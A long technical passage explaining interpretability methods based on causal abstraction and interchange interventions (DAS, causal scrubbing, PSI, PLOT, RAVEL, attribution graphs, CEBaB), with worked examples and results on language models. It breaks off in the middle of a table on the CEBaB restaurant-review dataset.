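The sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and β controls how gradual the boundary is. Wu and colleagues lowered β from 50 to 0.1 during training. For a coordinate ten places inside one boundary and far from the other, m rises from about 0.55 to almost exactly 1. Because the blend changes smoothly, gradient descent can move the boundaries. After training, they rounded every m to 0 or 1, which left an ordinary swap.

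| Algorithm | Highest IIA | Typical IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Both limits | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Midpoint | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Interval | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The first two algorithms did far better than a random rotation, and the other two only slightly better. The checks seemed complete by about layer 10, a few tokens before the end of the prompt, and later layers copied the results to the last token. Each variable needed only 5 to 10 percent of the coordinates, roughly 200 to 400.

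An IIA of 0.90 is higher than Alpaca's own accuracy, which can happen because a swap sometimes corrects a mistake. On 1,000 prompts that Alpaca had answered wrongly, the "both limits" algorithm still reached an IIA of 0.71. Wu and colleagues suggest that Alpaca used the same mechanism on these prompts and narrowly missed the right answer.

They then froze the learned rotations and changed the prompts. A rotation trained with limits of 5.49 and 8.49 had an IIA of 0.94 on those limits and 0.95 on limits of 2.51 and 5.51. The IIA was 0.83 when they added an irrelevant sentence ("Pigeons love rooftop cinema nights") to the start of the prompt. It was also 0.83 when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No", although the match weakened in the last few layers, where Alpaca apparently prepares the specific word to output.

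These transfer tests matter because DAS can find directions that raise IIA even in a network that has learned nothing. Geiger and colleagues had already found on the pairs task that IIA stayed at chance in small untrained networks but rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input, which gave DAS more random directions to search. Wu and colleagues tried boundless DAS on an untrained model with Alpaca's architecture. It reached an IIA of up to 0.69, about the same as always giving the most common answer, and then fell to 0 on every transfer test. Alpaca's rotations passed the same tests, which is better evidence than its IIA of 0.90 alone, though the tests can't rule out an algorithm that nobody has tried.

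### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, takes almost the opposite approach from interchange interventions. It replaces everything that is irrelevant under the hypothesis and checks whether performance stays the same.

The researcher states which parts of the network correspond to which steps of the algorithm. Scrubbing then replaces each part's activations with those from a random input. If the part corresponds to a step, the input must be one on which that step has the same value. In the hand-built network, for example, u1 and u2 hold (0, 1) on the input (0, 1, 0, 1). Scrubbing may replace these values with (1, 0), which also means that the first pair differs, but not with (0, 0). The procedure works backwards from the output, choosing new inputs at each step, so one scrubbed run can combine activations from dozens of inputs.

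Many earlier studies had tested whether activations were irrelevant by setting them to zero or to their average. Redwood Research objected that this puts the network in states it never normally reaches. Replacing them with activations from another real input preserves their usual range and variety, and removes only their connection to the current input.

One test used a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. The researchers had a three-part explanation of how it does this, and they used scrubbing to score different versions of that explanation. A score of 100 percent matches the ordinary network's performance, and 0 percent matches what random labels would give. Two versions that each left out one of the more detailed claims scored 88 and 84 percent. The full explanation scored 72 percent, so some of its details were wrong or missing.

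The second test concerned induction, in which a language model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts B when A appears again. The usual simple account of how a two-layer model does this kept only 35 percent of the performance. A revised account, in which the model compares three consecutive tokens instead of one and information can also travel by other routes, kept 86 percent.

Scrubbing can't separate two features that always occur together in the data, and it can pass an incomplete hypothesis. In the extreme case, a hypothesis that every detail of the input matters at every step allows no replacements, so it passes automatically. A good score therefore means little unless the hypothesis also rules out many details as irrelevant.

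Buck Shlegeris, one of the developers, later commented on the post that its main contribution had been negative results, which led the team to abandon interpretability a few months later. He doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy model. Another commenter agreed that explanations usually score poorly under the method, but pointed out that researchers had used it with some success on small models.

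### What later work changed

DAS is still in regular use. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses it to study addition in Llama, and learns only the directions to be swapped instead of a full rotation. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses it to study how language models choose pronouns.

*Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) examines what a middling IIA means. The team trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, to compute "(o1 and o2) or o3", where each part is true half the time. DAS found a location that behaved like the final answer on about 78 percent of swaps. Using a slightly relaxed version of the 2021 cliques, Li and colleagues found that the swaps worked well among inputs where "o1 and o2" was false. On those inputs the answer equals o3, which suggests that the location held only o3 rather than a noisy copy of the answer. A location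 holding only o3 would fail only when the source's o3 is false and the two inputs disagree about "o1 and o2", so about 81 percent of swaps would be correct, which supports this reading. Li and colleagues then added "o1 and o2" to the high-level model as a separate variable, and DAS found a near-perfect match for it elsewhere in the network.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) compared edited activations with natural ones and found that DAS and two other common methods often produce unusual internal states, even when the outputs match the predictions. The pattern (1, 1) in the hand-built network was a simple example.

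Rotation is only one kind of map, and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reran the pairs task with more flexible, nonlinear maps. DAS also normally needs a complete high-level model before training can start, and *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) aims to loosen that requirement.

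## The position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question

Training DAS requires a predicted answer for every swap, and researchers normally get these predictions by running an algorithm they wrote in advance. This works for price limits, but nobody can write a short algorithm that answers science questions. Researchers may still want to know about one part of such a task, such as what the model would answer if the correct option came fourth instead of second. Multiple-choice questions help show how much of a high-level model researchers need to supply.

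### Position and label

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a shared test for interpretability methods, because researchers had often evaluated new methods with measures of their own choosing. One track scores methods that find which parts of a model matter for a task. The other scores methods that find a named variable, using IIA for most tasks. The base and source inputs come in fixed pairs, so every method is tested on the same swaps. Researchers can also submit their results for scoring on a private test set.

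The benchmark's simplest multiple-choice task has 260 questions about the colours of objects, and each prompt contains the fact needed to answer it. One prompt states that coconuts are brown, asks what colour they are, and offers four colours with the labels X, C, P and A. Brown comes second, so the answer is C. The high-level model has two variables:

- Position = the place of the correct option, from 1 to 4
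- Answer = the label at that position

The rule for Position is just a lookup table from prompts to numbers, which for science questions amounts to an answer key. It doesn't describe how the network finds the right option.

Suppose a source question has the labels K, B, Q and D, and its fourth option is correct. If we copy its Position into the coconut question, the answer should change from C to A, the coconut question's fourth label. If we copy its Answer instead, the answer should change to D. If the answer stays at C in either case, the edit had no effect.

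Only pairs that differ in both position and labels separate the two variables like this. The benchmark also includes pairs that differ only in position and pairs that differ only in labels. When only the labels differ, copying Position should change nothing, so an edit with no effect always passes. Such an edit fails on the other two kinds of pairs and scores 0.33 overall, which is the baseline for the results below.

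### A list of answers and a rule

IIA depends only on the high-level model's output. Paolo Muratore and Mackenzie Mathis use this fact in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (PSI), so their method needs only a list of possible answers, one for each value of the variable, and a rule for how the answer should change after a swap.

For the coconut question, the list is X, C, P, A. The method then takes the model's own probability p for each label and calculates

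Z = p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ and qᵢ = pᵢ / Z

Z is the total probability on the listed labels, and q is each label's share of Z. If the model gives C a probability of 0.70 and each of the other three labels 0.05, then Z is 0.85, and q is about 0.82 for C and 0.06 for each of the others.

In this task, the base question should take on the source question's q. Suppose the source's q is (0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.90), with most of the probability on D. The target for the coconut question then puts 0.90 on A, its fourth option. The numbers carry over because both lists are in order of position, even though the two questions share no labels.

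The edit itself is the same kind of swap as in DAS:

h_new = π h_source + (I − π) h_base, where π = AᵀA

The rows of A are the directions to be swapped. They have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Multiplying by π keeps the part of an activation vector that lies along those directions, and multiplying by I − π keeps the rest. If A consists of the chosen rows of the DAS rotation R, this formula gives the same result as the earlier one.

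What differs is the training signal. PSI pairs questions at random, makes the swap and adjusts A to reduce

−Σ tᵢ log pᵢ = H(t) + KL(t ‖ q) − log Z

where t is the target and p, q and Z now come from the edited run. H(t) depends only on the target. The KL term is zero when the edited model's q equals the target, and the last term is small when most of the probability stays on the listed labels. For the multiple-choice tasks, Muratore and Mathis trained on the KL term and dropped −log Z.

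Writing the list or the rule for the answer's position doesn't require an answer key, but other variables can require more knowledge. For the carried 1 in 47 + 28, the list is 75 (with the carry) and 65 (without it), and writing it requires knowing how to add.

### Comparison with DAS

The table gives the IIA for Position at each model's best layer. Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 are open language models with about 2 billion, 8 billion and 0.5 billion parameters, respectively. The science questions are at grade-school level.

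| Questions | Model | Copying the whole vector | DAS | PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | Gemma 2 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Colours | Llama 3.1 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Colours | Qwen 2.5 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Science | Gemma 2 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Science | Llama 3.1 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.92 |

The DAS figures come from the benchmark's published results, and PSI had more training data and more updates. When Muratore and Mathis gave both methods the same training budget at one layer of Gemma, DAS scored 0.92 and PSI 0.90. Both scored perfectly on pairs that differ only in position. On pairs like the coconut example, where both position and labels differ, DAS scored 0.86 and PSI 0.79, so the overall scores overstate how well both methods handle such pairs. PSI also did worse than DAS on every variable in a test of facts about cities, where the model often spread its probability thinly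 over the listed answers.

In the same layer of Gemma, the variety of sources affected PSI's IIA much more than the careful pairing of sources with bases that usually provides supervision. Shuffling the pairs lowered IIA by only 0.07 percentage points, while drawing the sources from a smaller set of questions lowered it by 5.6 points. Random pairing makes variety easy to get because any suitable question can serve as a source.

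Training on the model's own answers instead of the answer key also changes what the method finds. Gemma answered about 80 percent of the science training questions correctly. Muratore and Mathis trained one subspace on Gemma's own probabilities and another on the answer key, then tested both on new pairs, including 111 whose source question Gemma got wrong. After the swap, Gemma's answer matched its wrong choice on the source question in 86 percent of those pairs with the first subspace and 72 percent with the second. This makes sense because the swap copies the position the model chose, whether or not it is correct, and on these questions the answer key gives a different position.

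The subspaces worked for only some labels. When both questions used lowercase letters instead of capitals, every swap succeeded. When the base question used the digits 1 to 4 and the source kept the original letters, fewer than half succeeded, although Gemma answers 95 percent of digit-labelled questions correctly. DAS showed the same pattern. More than 90 percent of swaps from a digit-labelled source to a letter-labelled base succeeded. So the subspace holds the position even when the labels are digits, but Gemma apparently has another way to reach its answer.

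### Asking for a position directly

A swap requires a source question with the desired value. To do without one, Muratore and Mathis train a second matrix, G, which turns a request into an edit:

h_new = h_base + Aᵀ G (log-odds of requested q − log-odds of current q)

The log-odds compare each listed label with the last one. If the model already gives the requested probabilities, the difference is zero and nothing changes. Half of the requests in training come from the model's probabilities on other questions and half are random, so G also has to handle requests that no question in the data would produce.

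In Gemma, the edit produced the requested answer for 94.8 percent of held-out requests for a definite position. The same kind of controller reached 81.7 percent in a DAS subspace and 34.2 percent in a random one. The edit could also produce mixtures, such as an even split between two options, more accurately than a swap with the closest available source question.

A subspace that works well for swaps may not be the best one for control. Training A for both purposes raised control success by 7.9 points and lowered IIA by 1.9 points. Control is also more likely than swapping to produce off-distribution activations, because the values it writes into the subspace don't come from a real run. The method limits the size of the edit, but for this task it bases the limit on typical distances between whole activation vectors, so an edit confined to 16 directions can push further along them than an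 ordinary swap would.

### Finding the place by matching effects

With PSI, the investigator has less to write but still has to choose a layer and a token position, or train a subspace at each layer and position. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) keeps the full high-level model and instead reduces the search over layers and positions.

They describe each variable and each candidate location by the effect of swapping it. In the coconut example, swapping Position moves the answer from C to A, which we can write as −1 for C and +1 for A. Swapping Answer gives −1 for C and +1 for D. If swapping layer 17 moves most of the probability from C to A, then its effect resembles that of Position. PLOT combines such effects over many pairs and matches variables to locations by optimal transport, a method for moving quantities from one set of points to another at the lowest total cost. It chooses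 non-negative weights Πᵢⱼ to minimise

Σ Πᵢⱼ ‖uᵢ − vⱼ‖² + a smoothing term

where uᵢ is the effect of variable i and vⱼ is the effect of location j. Each variable has a fixed total weight to distribute. Locations have no such requirement when many of them are likely to be irrelevant, so most of Gemma's 26 layers can receive almost nothing. After choosing a layer, PLOT can repeat the matching on smaller parts of it, or pass it to DAS.

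| Method | Position | Answer | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS at every layer | 0.92 | 0.87 | 510 |
| DAS at the layers PLOT selects | 0.88 | 0.87 | 25 |
| PLOT alone | 0.76 | 0.96 | 68 |
| Learned mask | 0.77 | 0.94 | 15 |

The table shows IIAs for Gemma on the colour questions. PLOT is most useful here as a guide for DAS, where it cuts the running time by a factor of about 20 and lowers accuracy slightly. On its own, PLOT was about as accurate as a simpler method, the learned mask in the last row, but took more than four times as long. The mask chooses among the main directions in which a layer's activations vary.

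### Discovering the high-level model

A more ambitious approach learns the variables themselves from the network's activations. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) prove in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* that this is possible under certain conditions.

Saulus and colleagues mainly assume that low-level variables influence one another only through a small number of hidden factors. Neuron i affects neuron j exactly when some factor takes input from i and sends output to j. If we knew the factors, they would form a valid high-level model of the neurons. Recovering them from data also requires each factor to have at least one neuron that feeds only that factor and at least one that only that factor influences. They call such a neuron an anchor, and its connections show one factor's pattern without mixing from the others. The proof also relies on standard assumptions from causal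 discovery, including that no unmeasured variable influences several of the measured ones. The method needs the correct number of factors in advance.

At best, the data determine a factor's values only up to relabelling. If each factor is a linear function of its inputs, its scale and zero point can change without affecting the fit. Otherwise, any one-to-one recoding of its values fits equally well. A discovered factor also has no name, so someone has to work out whether it represents the position of the correct option or something else.

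Saulus and colleagues tried the method on five small networks trained to recognise multiples of 6 among numbers up to a million. They asked it for three factors and compared these with the concepts a person would use. One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2. The match with divisibility by 3 was much weaker, at 0.32 on a measure that also detects nonlinear relationships, but irrelevant properties such as divisibility by 7 scored at most 0.14. These results are encouraging, but they are the kind of evidence a probe provides. Intervening on a discovered factor to see whether the network's behaviour changes as predicted is the experiment that matters most here, and they leave it for future work.

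### Inputs a hypothesis explains

A hypothesis that fails on some inputs may still be right about others. Li and colleagues build on this idea by finding relaxed cliques, which are large groups of inputs in which swaps work in both directions for at least 98 percent of pairs. They then train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to. Without the classifier, the result would be partly circular, since a group selected for successful swaps will have a high IIA.

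Another test of position uses a prompt that describes ten people filling containers with drinks and asks, for example, who filled a cup. The hypothesis is that Gemma stores the relevant person's position in the list and uses it to retrieve the name. Only 24 percent of input pairs passed in both directions. The inputs that worked together were mostly about the first three people or the last one. A classifier using Gemma's internal features found new inputs on which the hypothesis had an IIA of 0.98. The hypothesis therefore works well for people near the ends of the list, but how Gemma retrieves the names in the middle needs another explanation.

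Repeating the procedure can also build a high-level model. In the logic task from the previous section, one split had revealed "o1 and o2" as a missing variable. When Li and colleagues split the inputs again for that variable, they also found o1. An earlier paper, *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, instead joined several partial models into one, using different models for different inputs.

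However, high IIA within a group can be trivial. In another test, a subspace meant to hold the language spoken in a city had an overall IIA of only 0.14, but about 0.98 among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping the language between two cities that share it should change nothing, so a subspace with no effect would also have high IIA. The groups in the list task are more informative because they include different positions, and swapping between positions should change the answer.

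### Margins of error for IIA

The comparison between PSI and DAS at equal budget used 122 pairs. With the conservative bound from Asiaee, the margin for a score between 0 and 1 is

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of random swaps and δ is the permitted chance of error. For 122 swaps and δ = 0.05, this is about 0.12, so scores of 0.92 and 0.90 don't establish that either method is better. (Comparing the methods pair by pair would give a narrower margin for the difference.) Turning the formula around gives the number of swaps needed for a chosen margin: 738 for 0.05, and more than 18,000 for 0.01.

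This margin, too, holds only if the experimenter fixes n in advance. To let people check the score as they go, Asiaee divides the permitted error among all possible stopping points. The n-th check gets

δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

and these amounts add up to δ however long the experiment runs. The price is a wider margin, about 0.095 after 1,000 swaps instead of 0.043.

A method based on betting can narrow it again. For each candidate value m of the true score, a hypothetical gambler starts with 1 unit of money and multiplies it by 1 + λ(result − m) after every swap, choosing the stake λ from earlier results only. If m is correct, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5 percent. We can therefore rule out every m for which the gambler reaches 20 units. In Asiaee's experiments, this made certifying a result 10 to 30 times more efficient.

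Experimenters may also want to test more of the swaps that look likely to fail. This distorts the average unless they weight each result by its intended probability divided by the probability actually used. Suppose digit-labelled questions should make up 10 percent of the test, but the experimenters raise their share to 55 percent. Each result from a digit-labelled question then gets a weight of 0.1/0.55, or about 0.18, and every other result gets a weight of 0.9/0.45, or 2. Drawing some swaps from the original distribution prevents any weight from becoming very large.

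These guarantees apply to a subspace chosen before the test swaps are drawn. The benchmark's figures for the best layer need extra caution, since the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high.

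## A city's country, continent and language

A language model's activations at the word "Paris" carry many facts about the city, including its country, continent and language, so an edit meant to change one can easily change the others. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), short for Resolving Attribute-Value Entanglements in Language Models, introduced a dataset to measure how well different methods avoid this. The dataset covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each of its 3,552 cities has six attributes: country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude.

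### Giving Paris another country

Suppose we want to give Paris the country of Tokyo and change nothing else. In Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the test goes as follows:

1. Run the model on a sentence that mentions Tokyo, such as "Tokyo is a large city", and save the residual stream at the last token of "Tokyo" in one layer.
2. Run the model on a question about Paris, such as "Paris is in the continent of".
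3. At the last token of "Paris" in the same layer, take the part of the vector that supposedly holds the country and replace it with the same part of the saved vector.
4. Let the later layers finish and read the answer.
5. Repeat with questions about the other attributes.

Llama processes text from left to right, and in this prompt the question comes after the city's name. The activations at "Paris" are therefore the same whichever attribute the question is about, so one edit has to produce the right answer to all six questions.

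| Attribute of Paris | No edit | Only the country changes | Continent and language follow the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | France | Japan | Japan |
| Continent | Europe | Europe | Asia |
| Language | French | French | Japanese |
| Time zone | Paris | Paris | Paris |
| Latitude | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| Longitude | 2 | 2 | 2 |

RAVEL's scoring treats the third column as correct. It uses two percentages and their average:

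- Cause = how often the target attribute takes the source city's value
- Iso (for isolation) = how often another attribute keeps its old value, averaged over all the other attributes
- Disentanglement score = (Cause + Iso) / 2

An edit that produced the last column every time would get 100 for Cause and 60 for Iso, because three of the five other attributes stay the same. Its overall score would be 80.

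Huang and colleagues generally use only questions that the model answers correctly without an edit, so an edit with no effect gets 0 for Cause and 100 for Iso, which averages to 50. An edit that turned Paris into Tokyo in every respect would also score 50. A method's score therefore means little unless it is well above 50.

### Facts that depend on one another

Whether the last column of the table shows a mistake depends on the causal model we have in mind. Any city in Japan is in Asia, and most people there speak Japanese. If the network uses the city's name to look up each attribute separately, then changing Paris's country to Japan should leave its continent as Europe. But the continent should change to Asia if the network works it out from the country. The Iso score is based on the first model, with separate lookups for every attribute, so an edit with a perfect RAVEL score would be a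 failed intervention under the second.

Huang and colleagues deliberately included attributes that are related in different ways. A city's country determines its continent, for example, while its time zone is only a good clue to its country. They accept that a perfect score may be impossible, and they treat attributes they can't separate as evidence about how knowledge is organised in the model.

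The results only partly match the real-world dependencies between the attributes. All five methods with direct supervision had trouble separating country from language, which isn't surprising. But they had just as much trouble separating latitude from longitude, although these were less correlated than the other pairs that Huang and colleagues discuss. This may be partly because both have numbers as answers. Language and continent could be separated.

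The layer also matters. For the best method's country edits, Iso rose from about 50 in layer 8 to 80 in layer 16. The model may derive some other attributes from the country between these layers, in which case an early edit would change them too, while a late edit would come after they were set. The scores don't test this explanation. A perfectly isolated edit would make the model represent Paris as being in both Japan and Europe. No real city has that combination, so the edited activation may be off-distribution.

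### Neurons, components, features and subspaces

The methods in the comparison differ mainly in the units they swap. The simplest method swaps some of the vector's 4,096 coordinates directly. Huang and colleagues chose these coordinates by learning a mask. Like the mask in boundless DAS, it blends base and source values, but it sets the blend for each coordinate separately.

Principal component analysis (PCA) instead finds the directions along which the activations vary most. PCA doesn't use country labels, so Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the country from the components, then swapped the components that had enough weight in the classifier. They also tried an adversarial probe, which looks for the directions whose removal makes the attribute hardest to predict.

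A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that copies an activation vector by way of a much larger set of features, with only a few features active at a time. The idea behind it is that a model may represent more concepts than it has neurons, in which case each neuron has to take part in several concepts. The autoencoder for Llama turned 4,096 numbers into 16,384 features and back again:

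f = max(0, W₁(h − b₂) + b₁)

h′ = W₂ f + b₂

Here h is the original vector, f is the list of features and h′ is the copy. Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the biases b₁ and b₂ to minimise

‖h − h′‖ + the sum of the features

Minimising the distance between h and h′ keeps the copy accurate, and minimising the sum discourages having many active features. Ideally, each feature responds to something recognisable, such as Japanese cities. To edit the country, we compute the features for both cities, replace the relevant values for Paris with those of the other city, and convert the result back into an activation vector. As with PCA, the features come without labels, so a classifier has to pick out the relevant ones.

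The autoencoder's copy of the vector is never perfect, so passing the vector through it changes the network's state even if we replace no features. The other methods don't have this problem, because a rotation can be undone exactly.

DAS learns the subspace directly from swaps. Ordinary DAS training rewards only a change in the target attribute, so Huang and colleagues added a version that also penalises changes in the others:

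loss = loss on the target attribute + average loss on the other attributes

They did the same for the mask. The table gives disentanglement scores for cities and other entities absent from training, and for familiar entities in new prompts.

| What the edit swaps | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
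| Adversarial probe directions | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Masked coordinates | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Masked coordinates, trained for isolation | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS subspace | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| DAS subspace, trained for isolation | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The SAE scores are slightly below what we would expect from leaving the network alone. Imperfect copying may explain some of the gap. The comparison also rather favors DAS over SAEs and PCA, because DAS is trained on the same kind of swap that the test uses, while SAEs and PCA rely on a classifier to estimate which units matter.

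Comparing the mask with DAS is fairer, because both learn from swaps and differ in whether they can combine coordinates. On new prompts, DAS scored 7.5 points higher. Training DAS for isolation, so that a swap leaves other attributes unchanged, added 8.3 points, about as much as the ability to combine coordinates did. Before that training, swapping the continent subspace also changed the time zone 62 percent of the time.

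Swapping more dimensions generally raises Cause but lowers Iso. The best method swapped only about 4 percent of the dimensions, or roughly 160 for Llama.

### Later comparisons

When Mueller and colleagues compared methods on their benchmark in 2025, DAS again did best at finding variables, and SAE features did no better than the plain coordinates of the activation vector. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that teams in a public competition on the benchmark later that year made substantial improvements with nonlinear maps.

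Methods that learn their units without labels have also improved. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides activation space into regions and gives each region its own directions. On the benchmark's questions about a city's continent, country and language, these units beat PCA and SAE features by 3 to 16 points. They also beat masked coordinates in five of six cases. A mask trained on swaps still chose which units to edit, so the method needed labels at that stage.

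These comparisons mostly leave out another candidate, the hidden units inside an MLP, which many researchers call neurons. RAVEL and the 2025 benchmark use "neuron" for a coordinate of the vector under study, usually the residual stream. Each MLP unit applies its own nonlinear function, so there is more reason to expect a single one to have a recognisable role.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that explanations built from MLP neurons can be as compact as those built from SAE features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model chose a singular or plural verb. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report similar results in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* for a larger open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations on each run raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9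 percent. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Another model could use the description to tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy.

So training an autoencoder before looking for units to edit may be unnecessary. But random text is an easy comparison, and predicting when a neuron fires doesn't show that editing it can change a city's country without changing its language.

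### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Sometimes one fact *should* change when another does. To complete the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model could first infer that Dallas is in Texas and then retrieve Austin as the capital of Texas. If we replace Texas with another state between these two steps, the answer should change to that state's capital. A model that had memorised the answer would have no intermediate step at which to make this change.

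Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for this intermediate step in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. They used an attribution graph, which shows how features inside a model influence one another and the output on one particular prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) set out the method in a companion paper. It works roughly like this:

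1. Train a cross-layer transcoder. This resembles an SAE, but instead of copying a vector, it predicts the output of the MLP layers from their input. The one for Haiku had 30 million features.
2. Build a replacement model in which these features do the work of the MLP neurons. The attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, are copied from the original model's run on the prompt.
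3. Wherever the replacement differs from the original, add the difference back as an "error node".
4. Calculate how strongly each active feature affects later features and the output, then remove everything that contributes little.
5. Look at the texts that activate each remaining feature, label the features, and group similar ones by hand.

*CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for building these graphs, writes the strength of a link between two features as

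strength = f J g

where f is the vector that the earlier feature adds to the network and g is the vector that determines how the later feature responds. J describes how a change at the earlier point carries through to the later one. The calculation freezes the network's nonlinear steps as they were on this prompt, so J is just a matrix, and the strengths may be different on the next prompt.

In the graph for the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote the answer "Austin". This two-step route was expected, but the graph also contained a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

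The analysis so far describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues edited Haiku itself. They had chosen the feature labels and groups before seeing the effects of these edits. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the "say a capital" features, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features instead, Haiku's completion was no longer a capital.

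For the swap, they ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found the features for California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento".

This is good evidence that a variable for the state sits between the city and the capital. But it is a looser test than an interchange intervention, because the researchers chose how strongly to push the features instead of copying their exact values from the Oakland run. Replacing Texas with something other than a US state sometimes took a stronger push. Features are normally zero or positive, so suppressing them by setting them to a negative multiple of their usual value also produces an off-distribution activation. The prompt covers only the capital, so we can't tell from "Sacramento" whether the same edit would leave the model's answer about Dallas's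 time zone unchanged.

Arora and colleagues repeated the city, state and capital task with MLP neurons in place of transcoder features. They found small groups of neurons for individual steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and could change the answer by steering them. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) reports an automated version of the labelling, which found a group of features for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 such questions. In two of the other three, the features were present but the system missed them. These figures count correct labels in the graphs, not successful swaps.

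### What the replacement model leaves out

An error node makes the replacement model's numbers match the original's, but it doesn't explain what the missing part does. Because the attention patterns are copied from the original model, the graph can show that information about Dallas reached the end of the sentence, but not why the model attended to Dallas.

The editing method also guarantees some of the agreement between the graph and the edits. It holds activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, so effects before that layer have to match the graph's direct links. After that layer, the original model may do something the graph doesn't predict. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in the model's output. They estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then the graphs captured only a small fraction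 of the mechanisms.

A graph also covers only one prompt. A description of the connections that holds for every input would be more useful for planning a weight edit. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain why such a description is difficult to find even with perfect features. The features all communicate through a residual stream with far fewer dimensions than there are features, so their connections overlap. Two features that never occur together can have a large weight between them, which looks like part of an algorithm but does nothing useful.

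Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved away from trying to explain neural networks fully. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team had long aimed to break networks into interpretable parts and describe how the parts interact, but that a complete account had proved difficult. The team now concentrates on work that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also changed direction because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and because Anthropic increasingly needs to investigate why its models have misbehaved. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

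Lindsey is more hopeful about tools that translate activations into text, although they are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool. One copy of a language model turns an activation vector into a written description, and another copy rebuilds the vector from that description. The two copies are trained together to make the rebuilt vector as close as possible to the original. This training does not directly require the description to be true, so the team checked its findings with other methods.

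In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the older goal may still be achievable because researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. In a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of the neurons' positive and negative sides have one main job. If so, researchers could study a network's own neurons and avoid the errors that come with a replacement model. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentage depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included. In an otherwise favourable discussion, testingthewaters (2026) cautions in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that outsiders can't check whether the same methods work on the leading companies' models, because those models' architectures aren't public.

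## What a restaurant rating would be if the food had been bad

The city tests scored each edit against an assumption about which facts should change together. Text classifiers allow a more direct check, because someone can rewrite the input and run the model on it. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) contains such rewrites of restaurant reviews, so we can compare the rating a network gives when we edit its internals with the rating it gives a review rewritten to say the food was bad.

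The dataset started with 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable. Crowdworkers rewrote them by changing one of four aspects (food, service, ambiance or noise) while trying to leave the rest alone. They made the aspect positive, made it negative, or removed what the review said about its quality. With the rewrites, the dataset has 15,089 texts. Five people labelled the aspects of each text, and five gave it an overall rating from one to five stars.

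In one simplified example, a review that praises the lobster and the decor but complains of a rude waiter gets four stars. The rating drops to two stars if the lobster is terrible instead, and to three if the review doesn't mention the lobster.

The rewrites only approximate what the same diner would have written. One diner described a place as, at heart, a hotel restaurant, and the worker who rewrote the review to make it negative about noise replaced "hotel" with "extremely loud". The rating fell from three stars to one, but the edit also removed the mention of a hotel. The dataset has 176 pairs of rewrites that start from the same review and have the same goal, and the ratings in most pairs differ by at most one star.

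### Measuring an effect and an error

The classifier N gives a probability to each of the five ratings. The effect of a change is the difference between its outputs on the two texts:

effect = N(rewritten review) − N(original review)

An explanation method has to estimate this effect from the original review and a description of the change, without seeing the rewrite. Suppose the numbers are as follows:

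| Stars | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
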